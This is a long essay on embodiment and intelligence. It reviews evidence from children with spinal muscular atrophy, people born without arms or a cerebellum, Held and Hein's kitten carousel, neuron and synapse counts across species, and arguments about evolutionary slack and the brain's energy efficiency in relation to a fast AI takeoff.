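The treated toddlers moved far better than the untreated children in Zappa's study. On the same movement scale, the toddlers' median was 51.5, compared with 13 for Zappa's most severe subtypes and 32 for the mildest. Yet the toddlers' median cognitive score was 35 points lower. The two groups differed in age, in the test they took and in how they came to be studied, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much. But if movement were the main thing that children need to become intelligent, we would expect the treated toddlers to have the higher cognitive scores.

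The test itself is probably part of the explanation. Some of the cognitive tasks on the Bayley scales involve reaching for things or handling them, so a toddler with weak hands can fail a task she understands. Biagi and colleagues reply that examiners give credit for achieving the goal and don't penalize slow or clumsy movements. But that doesn't help a child who can't pick up a block at all.

Weak hands can't explain everything, though. Polido and some of the same colleagues had earlier used an eye-tracker to test 12 children with type 1, who answered by looking at a picture for two seconds. They matched identical figures as well as 12 healthy children did, but were slower and less accurate when they had to match figures to colours, capital letters to small ones, or numerals to number words. Some may have been unused to the equipment, and knowing letters and numerals also depends on teaching.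 Gnazzo and colleagues include a study that found intellectual disability in 29% of 31 treated children, who averaged nearly six years old. The researchers in that study chose among several tests. The girl and boy in Yang's report had obvious difficulties in daily life as well as low scores.

Selection could explain some of the difference between the older and newer studies. Treatment now keeps alive children with severe disease who would once have died before anyone could test them. If those children are the most likely to have cognitive problems, average scores would fall even if treatment harmed nobody.

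They might have such problems because SMA affects the brain directly. Cells throughout the body use the protein that people with SMA lack. In mice, a shortage of it reduces the birth of new neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and severe forms of the disease damage the cerebellum. Gnazzo and colleagues also describe 40 young children diagnosed with SMA through newborn screening. Fourteen scored below average on cognition, and ten of those 14 had only two copies of the backup gene. We would expect this if low levels of the protein harm the developing brain. But children with fewer copies usually move less too, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of movement.

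The remaining possibility is that children who can't explore learn less. If so, among children with the same disease, those who move more should think better. The evidence is inconsistent. Steffens and colleagues found this pattern for motor milestones and Biagi and colleagues found it for fine motor skill, but Zappa and colleagues found no relation, and the adults in Mix's study showed a slight relation in the opposite direction. In Biagi's study, fine motor skill was also related to language at least as strongly as to cognition (0.753 against 0.647), and an effect of the disease on the whole brain would explain both correlations as well as an inability to grasp toys would.

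So the low scores probably reflect a mixture of unsuitable tests and effects on the brain, and a lack of exploration may also contribute. Giving treated children Zappa's hands-free version of Raven's matrices once they are old enough would help to separate these explanations and show how much movement helps. The untreated children who scored 120 already show that some people can think normally with very little movement.

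### Recognising actions one cannot perform

SMA is an imperfect test because the disease may damage the brain as well as the muscles. Other researchers have studied people who lack one kind of movement and asked whether a particular ability depends on it.

According to the theory of motor simulation, we recognise what other people are doing by covertly imitating them. Watching someone wave activates the commands we would use to wave, and we use those commands to identify the movement. The theory became popular after the discovery of mirror neurons, cells in a monkey's brain that fire both when the monkey acts and when it watches the same action. It is an example of weak embodiment and doesn't require working muscles. People born without arms are a better test of it than paralysed people, because the part of their motor cortex that would have controlled the arms controls neighbouring parts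 of the body instead.

*Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) compared eight people born without complete arms with a control group of 27. Most of the eight had no arms or only short, rudimentary ones, but one had working hands attached near her shoulders. In the first experiment, participants watched an actress mime actions such as playing the guitar. They first saw a third of a second of each mime, then slightly longer versions, in up to 14 steps, until they could name the action. The eight needed a median of 4.3 steps and the control group needed 4.7, so the eight recognised ordinary hand actions at least as easily as people who had been performing them all their lives.

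The second experiment used films that reduced an actor to 12 moving dots, one on each main joint. The people without complete arms recognised a median of 10 of the 20 arm actions, compared with 14 for the control group. They had no such trouble with 20 actions that depended on other parts of the body. These results exclude one participant who also had no legs and did worse on both kinds of action. When an actor mimed the same arm actions in full view, the group recognised nearly all of them, so their difficulty came from the dot display.

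In an earlier study of five of the same people, two had done well with the dots, and Vannuscorps and Caramazza had concluded that vision could work without simulation even in extreme conditions. They changed their minds after testing three more people and reanalysing the data. They now think that simulation helps when what we see is hard to make out, much as lip-reading helps us follow speech in a noisy room.

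Studies of hand postures provide similar evidence. In *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of hands in easy and awkward positions and asked whether each was a left or right hand. Seventeen people born with one hand were slower than two-handed people at judging the awkward positions. Sixteen people who had lost a hand later in life performed about as well as two-handed people, and those who felt more in control of their phantom hand were faster. Experience of moving a hand seems to help with this task, but people who have never had a second hand can still do it.

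The face has a similar role in theories about emotion. Some researchers think we have to covertly imitate a smile to recognise it quickly and accurately. Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020), in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, tested this on 11 people with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition that paralyses the face from birth. The five tests were deliberately hard and included naming an expression after seeing it for 150 milliseconds, judging a state of mind from the eyes alone, and telling real smiles from fake ones.

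Only two of the 11 reached the researchers' standard on all five tests, but the standard was strict. To pass a test, a participant had to score no more than 0.85 standard deviations below the average of 25 highly educated young adults. About one in five people from that comparison group would fail any one test, and if the tests were independent, about two-thirds would fail at least one of the five. The real proportion would be lower, because scores on such tests are usually correlated. Still, the nine failures are weaker evidence against the paper's title than they first appear. Moebius syndrome also often affects vision, and seven of the nine did at least as badly at recognising whose face they were looking at, or at identifying emotions from a voice.

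Vannuscorps and colleagues base their argument on the two people who passed. Neither could move their face more than slightly, and when they tried to imitate six expressions, people watching on video couldn't tell the expressions apart. These two cases show that someone can recognise expressions efficiently without being able to make them, but not that people with working faces never use simulation.

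A defender of embodiment can accept this evidence and argue that understanding depends on the other senses instead. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) points out that someone who has never grasped a cup has seen thousands of people do it, and may understand grasping by simulating what it looks like. Studies of missing limbs therefore count against the view that motor simulation is necessary, but not against the view that some kind of sensory simulation is. This is a fair reply, but it gives up the distinctive role of movement. If watching other people is enough, a mind may need a body with eyes, or at least a source of images, but not a body it can move.

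### Kittens in a carousel

The strongest experimental evidence that watching is not enough comes from kittens. In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein took ten pairs of kittens raised in the dark and put them in a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair walked around, and a mechanism moved the other along with it, so the second kitten saw much the same things without walking.

The walkers went on to use their eyes normally. They stretched out their paws as they neared a surface, avoided an apparent drop and blinked when something approached. The riders failed these tests. Both kittens in a pair had received equivalent visual stimulation, so the difference must have come from whether their own movements had produced what they saw. This supports the developmental claim much more directly than a correlation among sick toddlers, because Held and Hein decided which kittens walked.

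The riders could not connect vision with movement, but the experiment included no test of reasoning comparable to Raven's matrices. It is not very surprising that an animal has to practise using its eyes to guide its movements before it can do so well. A child with SMA might have the same deficit without it affecting how she reasons about patterns or grammar.

Hein later proposed that eye movements provide an innate link from which other visually guided movement develops. If he was right, a severely paralysed child who can move her eyes still has the first stage of the process. He had also found that kittens can't learn to reach for what they see until they have learned to walk by sight. Human babies reach for objects months before they crawl, so we may not be able to infer much about children from the order of development in kittens.

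Giving a paralysed toddler a powered wheelchair is the nearest human equivalent to letting the riding kitten walk. In one study that Gnazzo and colleagues reviewed, 32 children with type 1, averaging just over two years old, received training in powered mobility. Their social and cognitive functioning improved gradually, by a clinically meaningful amount after eight to 16 weeks. Toddlers also improve over four months without training, so this is only weak evidence that choosing where to go helps a child develop. If it does help, moving a joystick with one finger may be enough to get the benefit.

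### What paralysis leaves in place

Fifteen of the 22 children in Zappa's study drove powered wheelchairs, eight of them with a small joystick. All but one went to school or kindergarten, at least for part of the year. Their senses worked, and other people carried them around and talked to them. Most had also been able to move a little as babies, since their first symptoms appeared at an average age of 4.4 months. Strictly speaking, none of this is evidence about people who have never moved.

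Evidence from people with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) doesn't show how people would think without the brain's machinery for movement, because SMA, like a spinal injury, leaves most of that machinery in place. A child whose muscles don't respond may still plan to reach for a toy, and that planning could contribute to how she thinks. People born without a cerebellum are a more direct test of whether it does, although they still have the brain's other motor areas.

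All of this evidence is therefore about muscle control, not the absence of a body. It is enough to reject the strict developmental claim for limb movement, because children who have never sat, crawled or walked can reason well above the average for their age. It also counts against any constitutive claim that every thought involves moving the limbs. It doesn't count against theories that tie intelligence to the senses or to physiology.

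Children with severe SMA also still act, if only barely. When a child raises an eyebrow and sees her mother bring the right book, she learns how to get that result again. She may be able to make only two signals, but she can cause many different effects with them because other people respond by moving for her.

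## How much of the brain is given to controlling the body?

No one can directly measure how much of the brain is given to controlling the body, and indirect estimates range from about a seventh to nearly all of it. The share matters because part of the case for a fast takeoff is that engineers could leave out whatever the brain uses to run a body. The larger that share is, the less they would have to build.

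Some of the disagreement comes from whether people count grams, neurons or the connections between neurons. The rest comes from whether "running a body" means only keeping it alive, or also moving it, or also seeing, hearing and feeling with it.

### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped to develop a way of counting neurons by turning brain tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei. Each neuron has one nucleus, so researchers can count the nuclei in a small sample, check how many of them carry a protein typical of neurons, and scale up. With this method she and her colleagues found an average of 86 billion neurons in men's brains, as they reported in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain* (2009). Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, breaks the total down by region:

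| Part of the brain | Mass | Share of mass | Neurons | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex, with the white matter beneath it | 1,233 g | 82% | 16 billion | 19% |
| Cerebellum | 154 g | 10% | 69 billion | 80% |
| Everything else, including the brainstem and basal ganglia | about 120 g | 8% | about 0.7 billion | under 1% |

The circuits that keep a person breathing are in the bottom row. If "running a body" means only keeping it alive, that takes up very little of the brain. Running a body takes up most of the brain only if it includes movement or the senses, and most of the neurons only if it includes the work of the cerebellum.

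The often-cited figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from only four brains, with counts between 79 and 95 billion, so the true average for men could be from 73 to 99 billion. Another team used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion, with a plausible range of 61 to 73 billion. The two ranges barely overlap, and Goriely finds no satisfactory explanation for the difference. Counts of neurons in the cortex vary even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies with averages of roughly 10, 16.5 and 21 billion.

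The cerebellum's share is more reliable than the totals. Herculano-Houzel also cites counts by other methods of 101 billion neurons in the cerebellum and 21 to 26 billion in the cortex. If those counts are right, the brain has over 120 billion neurons, but about 80% are still in the cerebellum.

### The elephant's cerebellum

If every neuron in the cerebellum were for movement, controlling the body would take up about four-fifths of our neurons. The African elephant's brain might suggest that they are. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted the neurons in half of one adult male's brain and doubled the result to get 257 billion, three times the human figure. Of these, 251 billion were in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex weighed more than twice as much as a person's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human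 number.

The other mammals studied have, on average, 4.2 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex. The human ratio is about the same, at 4.3, but the elephant's is 44.8. At the usual ratio, the elephant's cerebellum would have about 24 billion neurons, which leaves about 227 billion unexplained.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suspect that the extra neurons are for the trunk, which has a highly sensitive tip and no bones or joints to limit how it bends. They think the very low sounds elephants use to communicate are a less likely explanation, because bats that navigate by sound have a relatively large cerebellum only because their cortex is small. They call the trunk explanation a speculation, and data from one elephant can't settle the matter. If they are right, the trunk accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the elephant's neurons.

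People have no such surplus, so we can't explain the human cerebellum in the same way. Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) treats the steady ratio of about four to one as a sign that the cortex and cerebellum evolved to work together, on thinking as well as on movement. She adds that as primates evolved, the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, grew along with the parts of the cerebellum it connects to. That growth is better evidence of the cerebellum's role in thinking than the ratio is, because the ratio is roughly the same in rodents, whose cortex and cerebellum may both be largely occupied with sensing and moving.

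### Comparing brain size with body size

The psychologist Harry Jerison took a different approach in the 1970s. A larger body has more muscle to direct and more skin to feel with, so it should need a larger brain. Whatever brain an animal has beyond that should be available for other things. Jerison's formula for the brain mass to expect in a mammal, with both masses in grams, is:

expected brain mass = 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3)

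The power of two-thirds comes from geometry. When an animal gets bigger without changing shape, its surface area grows in proportion to its mass to the power of two-thirds, so the formula makes sense if the demands on the brain depend on the body's surface area. Dividing an animal's actual brain mass by its expected brain mass gives the encephalization quotient, or EQ.

For a person who weighs 65 kg, 65,000^(2/3) is about 1,617, and multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain mass of 194 g. The table compares this with the elephant's, assuming it weighed five tonnes.

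| | Person | Elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass | 65 kg | 5,000 kg |
| Expected brain mass | 194 g | about 3,510 g |
| Actual brain mass | about 1,350 g | about 4,620 g |
| EQ | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Surplus | about 1,160 g | about 1,110 g |
| Neurons in the cortex | 16 billion | 5.6 billion |

Taken literally, the formula assigns 14% of the human brain to the body and leaves 86% free. Counting neurons and assigning the whole cerebellum to movement gives nearly the reverse split.

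It also gives the elephant about as much spare brain as the person. The elephant's surplus depends on its weight (about 1.6 kg if it weighed four tonnes, and 0.7 kg if it weighed six), but it is large in every case. People stand out only when we divide the two masses instead of subtracting them, and it is hard to see why we should divide. If the spare tissue does the thinking, intelligence should depend on how much of it there is. Herculano-Houzel makes the related point that, of two brains with the same EQ, the larger has more neurons to spare.

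A more basic problem is that the "expected" mass is an average across mammals and doesn't measure how much brain a body needs. Mammals also use their brains to remember where they found food and decide whether to go back, so some of the 194 g is for thinking.

The average also depends on which species are included. Compared only with monkeys and apes, people have an EQ of just over 3, which would mean the body needs about a third of the brain. Herculano-Houzel compared people with a sample of primates that left out the great apes, and found that the human brain was within 10% of the expected size. By Jerison's reasoning, the body would then need nearly all of the brain. She concludes that gorillas and orangutans have unusually large bodies, rather than that people have unusually large brains. The same method can therefore put the body's share of the brain at 14%, a third or nearly all of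 it.

### Do neurons follow body size?

EQ is also a poor guide to intelligence. Capuchin monkeys have a much higher EQ than gorillas, but gorillas do better on cognitive tests. Herculano-Houzel argues that this is because brain mass, which the formula predicts, is a poor measure of the number of neurons.

In rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy, because the neurons also get larger. In primates, it is only about 11 times as heavy. A capybara, a giant rodent, has a 75 g brain with 1.6 billion neurons, while a capuchin monkey has a 52 g brain with 3.7 billion. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain would weigh about 35 kg.

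The elephant supports her view. It has about 0.7 billion neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum, the same as a person, although its body is perhaps 75 times as heavy. Those parts of its brain weigh more than four times as much as ours, so a huge body seems to come with bigger neurons there, or more supporting cells, but not more neurons.

Her critics reply that neuron numbers do follow body mass among related animals. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, during a dispute about whether *Tyrannosaurus rex* was as clever as a monkey. Using data that Herculano-Houzel had helped to collect, they calculated that body mass explains about 80% of the variation among mammals in the number of neurons in the forebrain, which includes the cortex. Among primates it explains about 90%, and people have about as many forebrain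 neurons as we would expect from their weight.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because body mass predicts neuron numbers well within a group like the primates but badly between groups, as the capybara and the capuchin show. Caspar and colleagues find this correlation puzzling unless larger bodies place some demand on the forebrain. They point to southern elephant seals, whose males are much larger than the females and have brains averaging 1,431 g, compared with 899 g for females. The extra brain mass is probably not all for thinking.

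Even a perfect correlation between body size and number of neurons wouldn't show what share of the neurons controls the body. People with long legs tend to have long arms, but that doesn't mean arms exist to serve legs. Larger animals may simply be able to find enough food to support more neurons.

Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, analysed 1,504 species of mammal and found that no single power of body mass fits them all, because brain mass rises more slowly with body mass in large animals than in small ones. Jerison's formula uses a fixed power, so it understates the relative brain size of the largest mammals.

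Venditti and colleagues also found that primates' brains grew far more than their body size can explain. Brain mass increased along more than 80% of the branches of the primate family tree, while body mass increased along fewer than 65%. On the branch that leads to humans, brain size relative to body size changed about 23 times as fast as the background rate for mammals. Some of the extra brain may be there because primates do unusually difficult things with their bodies. Venditti and colleagues list the use of vision to guide the hands as one possible cause of the primate trend. The trend is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that most of the human brain is for something other than running a body.

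### Living without a cerebellum

Comparisons between species can't show whether a person needs the cerebellum to think. People who lack one provide a more direct test. In 2015 Yu and colleagues described a woman who was 24 when doctors discovered that she had no cerebellum, so a person can at least reach adulthood without one.

Such cases are rare, many of those affected die young, and the few who have been studied differ considerably from one another. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* describes a continuing debate about how much the condition affects people's lives. Most patients have some remnants of the cerebellum, and some have other abnormalities. The patient in that case study also had malformed folds on both sides of the cortex.

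In *The Cerebellum Beyond Motor Control*, Bricken (2022) quotes an interview with Jonathan, a man born without a cerebellum. He sat up, walked and talked late. He can't balance on a bicycle, and he gave up driving because his reactions are slow. His sister describes him as a great listener who isn't introspective and doesn't have the deeper conversations that build close relationships, and he agrees with her. This suggests that he lacks more than coordination, but an interview is weaker evidence than cognitive tests, and many people with an intact cerebellum would fit the same description. His late talking could also have been a motor problem rather than a cognitive one, because speech depends on fine control of the mouth and throat.

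Damage to a previously working cerebellum is more informative. Bricken quotes a summary of research on patients with localized cerebellar damage, who had problems with attention, working memory, naming things, counting, spatial tasks, planning and abstract reasoning. A syndrome of cognitive problems after such damage is named after the neurologist Jeremy Schmahmann. If the cerebellum only controlled movement, damage to it shouldn't make abstract reasoning worse.

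People born without a cerebellum can live without one, even though damage to it causes so many problems in others, because they have had a lifetime to adapt. Bricken describes a lawyer, known as EG, who learned at 25 that she had no left temporal lobe, a region that is central to language in most people. She had taught herself Russian and scored in the 98th percentile for vocabulary, because the right side of her brain had taken over. Her case doesn't show that the left temporal lobe has nothing to do with language, and a person who manages without a cerebellum likewise doesn't show that other people think without using theirs. Such cases are still relevant to engineers, who care more about which parts a mind can do without than about which parts it normally uses.

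### Language in the cerebellum and planning in the motor cortex

Brain scans also show that the cerebellum is active during tasks that seem to have nothing to do with movement. Bricken cites a review of 275 scanning studies that found activity there during problem solving, several kinds of memory, and smelling. This is weak evidence by itself, because people in scanners move their eyes and press buttons, and they may silently pronounce the words they read.

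A study of language by Colton Casto, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, published in January 2026, addresses much of this problem. Harvard Medical School reported that they used scans of more than 800 people who performed 26 tasks between them, including reading, listening, speaking, mathematics and memory exercises. John (2026) explains in *New Study Sheds Light on the Brain's "Extended Language Network"* that most researchers average their scans across people. That obscures detail in the cerebellum, where regions with different functions are close together and their positions vary from person to person. Casto and colleagues first located the regions that responded to language in each person, then checked what else those regions responded to.

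They found four such regions. Three also responded to other things, such as movement, difficult non-language tasks, or meaningful images. The fourth responded only to language, much like the language areas of the cortex. If its function were to move the eyes or the tongue, it should have responded to movement tasks too.

The study shows that we can't assign the whole cerebellum, which contains 80% of the brain's neurons, to movement. It doesn't establish what proportion of the cerebellum is used for thinking, or that language depends heavily on the cerebellum. John notes that damage to the language areas of the cortex can destroy most of a person's language, while damage to the cerebellum usually causes subtler problems.

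In 2023 Gordon and colleagues found that the motor cortex also contains regions linked to planning. Older diagrams show it as a strip divided among body parts such as the foot, hand and face. Researchers usually name a brain area after the first function they notice, and movement is easy to notice because an injury that stops a patient's hand from working is obvious at once, while an examination may miss a slight loss of ability to plan.

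### Neurons, connections and computation

A neuron count gives every neuron equal weight, but those in the cerebellum are unusually simple. Nearly all are granule cells, tiny neurons that each receive only about four or five connections, or synapses, while a neuron in the cortex receives roughly 1,000 to 10,000. Synapses matter because the brain stores much of what it learns by changing their strength. They are the nearest equivalent to the parameters of an artificial neural network, the numbers that training adjusts.

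A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes:

- **Cortex:** 16 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each (the low figure) have 16 trillion synapses.
- **Granule cells:** 69 billion neurons with five synapses each have about 0.35 trillion.
- **Purkinje cells:** these much larger neurons of the cerebellum number only about 15 million, but each receives 10,000 to 100,000 synapses, which adds 0.15 to 1.5 trillion.

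So the cerebellum has between 0.5 and 1.9 trillion synapses, roughly 3% to 10% of the combined total for the cerebellum and cortex. Its share would be lower if cortical neurons average more than 1,000 synapses. The cerebellum has 80% of the brain's neurons but probably no more than a tenth of its synapses, so the elephant's 251 billion cerebellar neurons are less impressive than they sound.

As a check, we can estimate how much of the brain handles language, one of the abilities we least associate with controlling the body. The classic language areas of the cortex, Broca's and Wernicke's, cover about three of the roughly 50 areas on the standard map. If the areas were equal in size, language would take up about 6% of the cortex, or about a billion neurons and a trillion synapses. That is 1% of the brain's neurons but over 5% of its synapses. For comparison, PaLM, one of the largest language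 models of 2022, had 540 billion parameters.

These figures could be wrong by a factor of ten. The areas aren't equal in size, Broca's area also helps to control speech, and the calculation leaves out the language regions in the cerebellum. A synapse also isn't quite the same as a parameter. The result is still useful because it shows that we can't conclude much from a small share. Language takes up only a few per cent of the brain on either count, but that doesn't mean the rest is for the body.

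The number of synapses in a network is a measure of how much it can store. The amount of computation it does each second also depends on how often signals cross each synapse and how much processing happens when they do. A region with half as many synapses as another does five times as much computation if it uses each one ten times as often. To work out the body's share of the brain's computation, we would need to know how each region is wired and how active it is, and then decide which of that activity is for the body. The last step is the hardest, because the same region can help to catch a ball at one moment and to follow a sentence at the next.

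### Is most of the brain for the body?

More than half of the brain may well be given to the body, if that includes everything involved in staying alive, moving and sensing. The cerebellum and the other parts outside the cortex make up 18% of the brain's mass. Vision takes up roughly 30% of the cortex and hearing about 7%, which together add another 30% of the whole brain. That makes 48% before counting touch, smell and the motor cortex, which would probably push the total above half.

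But such a total includes many areas that also do other work. The children with SMA who scored well on Raven's matrices were solving visual puzzles, so they reasoned partly with their visual cortex. If we assign the visual cortex to the body, then much of their reasoning was done by an area we had counted as not for reasoning.

A majority is much harder to reach if we leave out the senses and count only the parts of the brain used for movement and staying alive. The cerebellum, the motor cortex and everything outside the cortex together make up well under half the brain's mass. The cerebellum adds little to a count of synapses. Only a count of neurons could give a majority, and that would require more than about 60% of the cerebellum's neurons to be for movement. The cerebellum's language regions and the effects of cerebellar damage show that some of it does other work, but nobody knows how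 much, so a majority is possible but unproven.

Most of the brain arguably takes part in sensing and moving, but it doesn't follow that a mind without a body could do without most of the brain. The only parts we can assign to the body with much confidence are those that regulate functions like breathing, and they are a small fraction of the total. An AI without motor control might still need much less machinery than a brain has, but how much less depends on how much of what the brain uses for sensing and moving is also needed for thinking, which we can't learn by weighing brains or counting their cells.

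## Did evolution optimise the brain for intelligence?

Not for intelligence alone. Natural selection favoured whatever helped animals to leave descendants, and thinking had to compete for energy with growing, digesting and fighting off disease. Some researchers infer that the brain falls well short of the best possible thinking machine, so an AI that reached human intelligence would soon pass it. This argument from slack covers more than the brain's control of the body, which is only one of several burdens that engineers might avoid:

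1. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and favoured intelligence only where it helped.
2. The brain therefore makes compromises that have nothing to do with thinking well. It controls a body, runs on little energy, fits through a birth canal, sends slow signals and repairs itself.
3. Engineers are free of many of these constraints.
4. So a machine could be much more intelligent than a person.
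5. So machines will pass human intelligence soon after they reach it.

The early steps have much better support than the later ones.

### What selection favoured

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that intelligence has disadvantages. A cleverer animal often needs more food and takes longer to mature, and if it is likely to die young, it has little time to benefit from what it learns. Econlib (2005) describes a similar argument by Arthur Robson that hunter-gatherers put so much into raising their children that they could never get it back if people died at the rate chimpanzees do, so big brains became an advantage only once people lived longer.

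Natural selection also spreads improvements slowly. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with two formulas from population genetics. A mutation that raises an animal's expected number of descendants by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population, and needs about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so, where *N* is the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations, whereas an engineer who finds a 3% improvement can use it the same day.

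But a slow search can still find a good design. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, when the best supercomputer of the time managed 10^16. They think engineers could avoid much of that computation, but they can't tell whether they would save a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. These figures measure how wasteful evolution's search for brains was, not how good the resulting brains are.

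Selection for thinking also seems to have been strong among our ancestors. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Yudkowsky considers a mutation that lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Instead, brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better algorithms must have made a bigger brain more worth having. The first premise is true of evolution as a whole, but in the last few million years evolution came closer to selecting for intelligence than the premise suggests.

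### The costs that engineers avoid

The birth canal is the best-known limit on the size of the human brain, but other limits may be stricter. Yudkowsky notes that some people have larger heads than average and their mothers survived childbirth, and that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. So there can't have been strong recent pressure for bigger brains, and engineers might gain less than they expect from removing the birth canal limit.

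The brain's slow signals seem to leave more room for improvement. Neurons fire around 100 times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve only about 100 steps in sequence. A computer processor can carry out billions, which gives computers a large advantage in any task that can't be done in parallel.

Self-repair is harder to assess. Living cells have to feed and repair themselves in place, while a technician can replace a faulty chip. The machinery that does this in cells takes up room in the brain, but it isn't clear how much it limits thinking.

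Scarce energy has two opposite effects on the brain's evolution. An animal that has to find every calorie can't fuel a huge or very fast brain, but it benefits from any change that gets more thinking out of each calorie. We should therefore expect room for improvement in the brain's size and speed, but not in how efficiently it uses energy.

Engineers also need computing power to simulate a physically realistic world, whereas evolution had a real one to work in. Shulman and Bostrom consider using robots in the real world instead, but think repeating important evolutionary developments that way might take millions of years. They expect an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning to work better than an imitation of nature. Such an environment could spare engineers much of the computation, but only if intelligence doesn't depend on the kind of world our ancestors moved around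 in.

### From chimpanzee to human

The last step of the argument depends on how hard it is to get from slightly below human intelligence to well above it. The closest natural comparison is between humans and chimpanzees, whose last common ancestor lived about 6 million years ago, only a few hundred thousand generations back. Yudkowsky describes the human brain as a scaled-up chimpanzee brain with a larger prefrontal cortex and an unknown number of smaller changes. He thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms. Evolution can enlarge an organ quickly, so human intelligence would have evolved sooner if a bigger brain had been enough.

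He infers that engineers who had built something like a chimpanzee's mind wouldn't need long to build a human one, since even evolution got from one to the other in a short time. He also sees no sign in the fossil record that each improvement took longer than the last, and knows of no reason for the difficulty to rise sharply just above the human level.

We would find intelligence in our own past however unlikely it was to evolve, because planets where it never evolved have nobody to notice. Shulman and Bostrom point out that complex learning and tool use evolved several times, which this bias can't explain. Octopuses, crows and elephants all have these abilities, although the last ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. This makes it less likely that animal intelligence was a fluke, but we have no second example of human-level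 intelligence.

The timing of evolutionary steps provides more evidence. Suppose someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear about it only if all five open. A lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a hundred will appear to take about the same time, because both had to open within the hour. By the same reasoning, the very unlikely steps in our evolution should be spread fairly evenly through the history of life, whatever their difficulty. If there were only a few, they should be hundreds of millions of years apart. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one such step happened in the 6 million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees.

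A sceptic may need only one hard step in the last 6 million years. The last hard step could easily fall in that period, because a civilisation can appear soon after it, and language is an obvious candidate. Yudkowsky thinks the period is too short to contain even one. Both sides agree that what was hard for evolution may be easy for engineers, and if the step was language, machines have already achieved it.

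A bigger difficulty is that differences between individual brains may explain only part of why people landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't. There are also many more people than chimpanzees, and people can talk, write and build on what others have learned. If most of our advantage came from becoming able to accumulate knowledge, it was a one-time gain, and an AI that learned from human text already has it. Yudkowsky replies that our ability to pool knowledge may still be slight, because people can't copy a skill from one head to another as programs could. He concedes that the first small ability to do so could still have brought most of the benefit.

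The comparison is decent evidence that evolution took little time to get from chimpanzee to human intelligence, but weaker evidence about how long it would take to go further. "Little time" here still means millions of years, and we have no way to convert that into months of engineering.

### Is the brain close to the limits of physics?

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell (2022) argues that the brain has much less room for improvement than all this suggests. If it used a million times more energy than physics requires, chips that matched its efficiency could still become a million times more efficient. He estimates that this would take perhaps two decades of ordinary progress, but it could take much less time in an intelligence explosion, a takeoff driven by AI systems that improve AI. If the brain is already near the limit, machines that match it will have little room left to improve,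 so the takeoff will be slower.

Cannell starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy that an ordinary computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information. The practical minimum is higher, because a signal that only just met the limit would be wrong half the time. Cannell calculates that the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt, depending on how reliable its signals have to be. He estimates that synapses need at least another 0.1 to 1 watt, because each signal takes many charged particles to convey its strength precisely. By his figures, the brain uses about 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times the total minimum, far less than a million times.

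Cannell explains the brain's apparent faults as consequences of this energy efficiency. Its radius could be about ten times smaller, but without extra cooling the same 10 watts would heat it to around 900°C. It could also run faster, but he estimates that a thousandfold speedup would take 10 kilowatts, and a millionfold speedup, to roughly the pace of a computer chip, would take 10 megawatts.

Yudkowsky disagrees about energy, putting the brain at about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit in a passage quoted in Cannell (2023), *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. In reply, Cannell roughly estimates that the brain uses 10^-13 joules per synaptic operation, based on 10 watts and 10^14 operations a second. A brain a million times more efficient would use 10^-19 joules per operation, which he considers too little for ordinary hardware to perform such an operation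 reliably. A reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, might manage with so little, but he expects it to be slow, bulky or very hard to build.

Both could be right, because Yudkowsky compares the brain with an absolute limit and Cannell compares it with the best machine anyone could practically build. The practical limit matters more for predicting a takeoff within the next few decades, and Cannell makes the more detailed case about that limit.

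### Does energy matter?

Even if Cannell is right about the brain's use of energy, energy may be the wrong thing to measure. One reader of his essay replied that birds fly very efficiently per calorie, but aeroplanes still beat them from New York to London because jet fuel is cheap and passengers want speed. Engineers likewise don't have to match the brain's efficiency if they can afford to give a machine a hundred times as much power.

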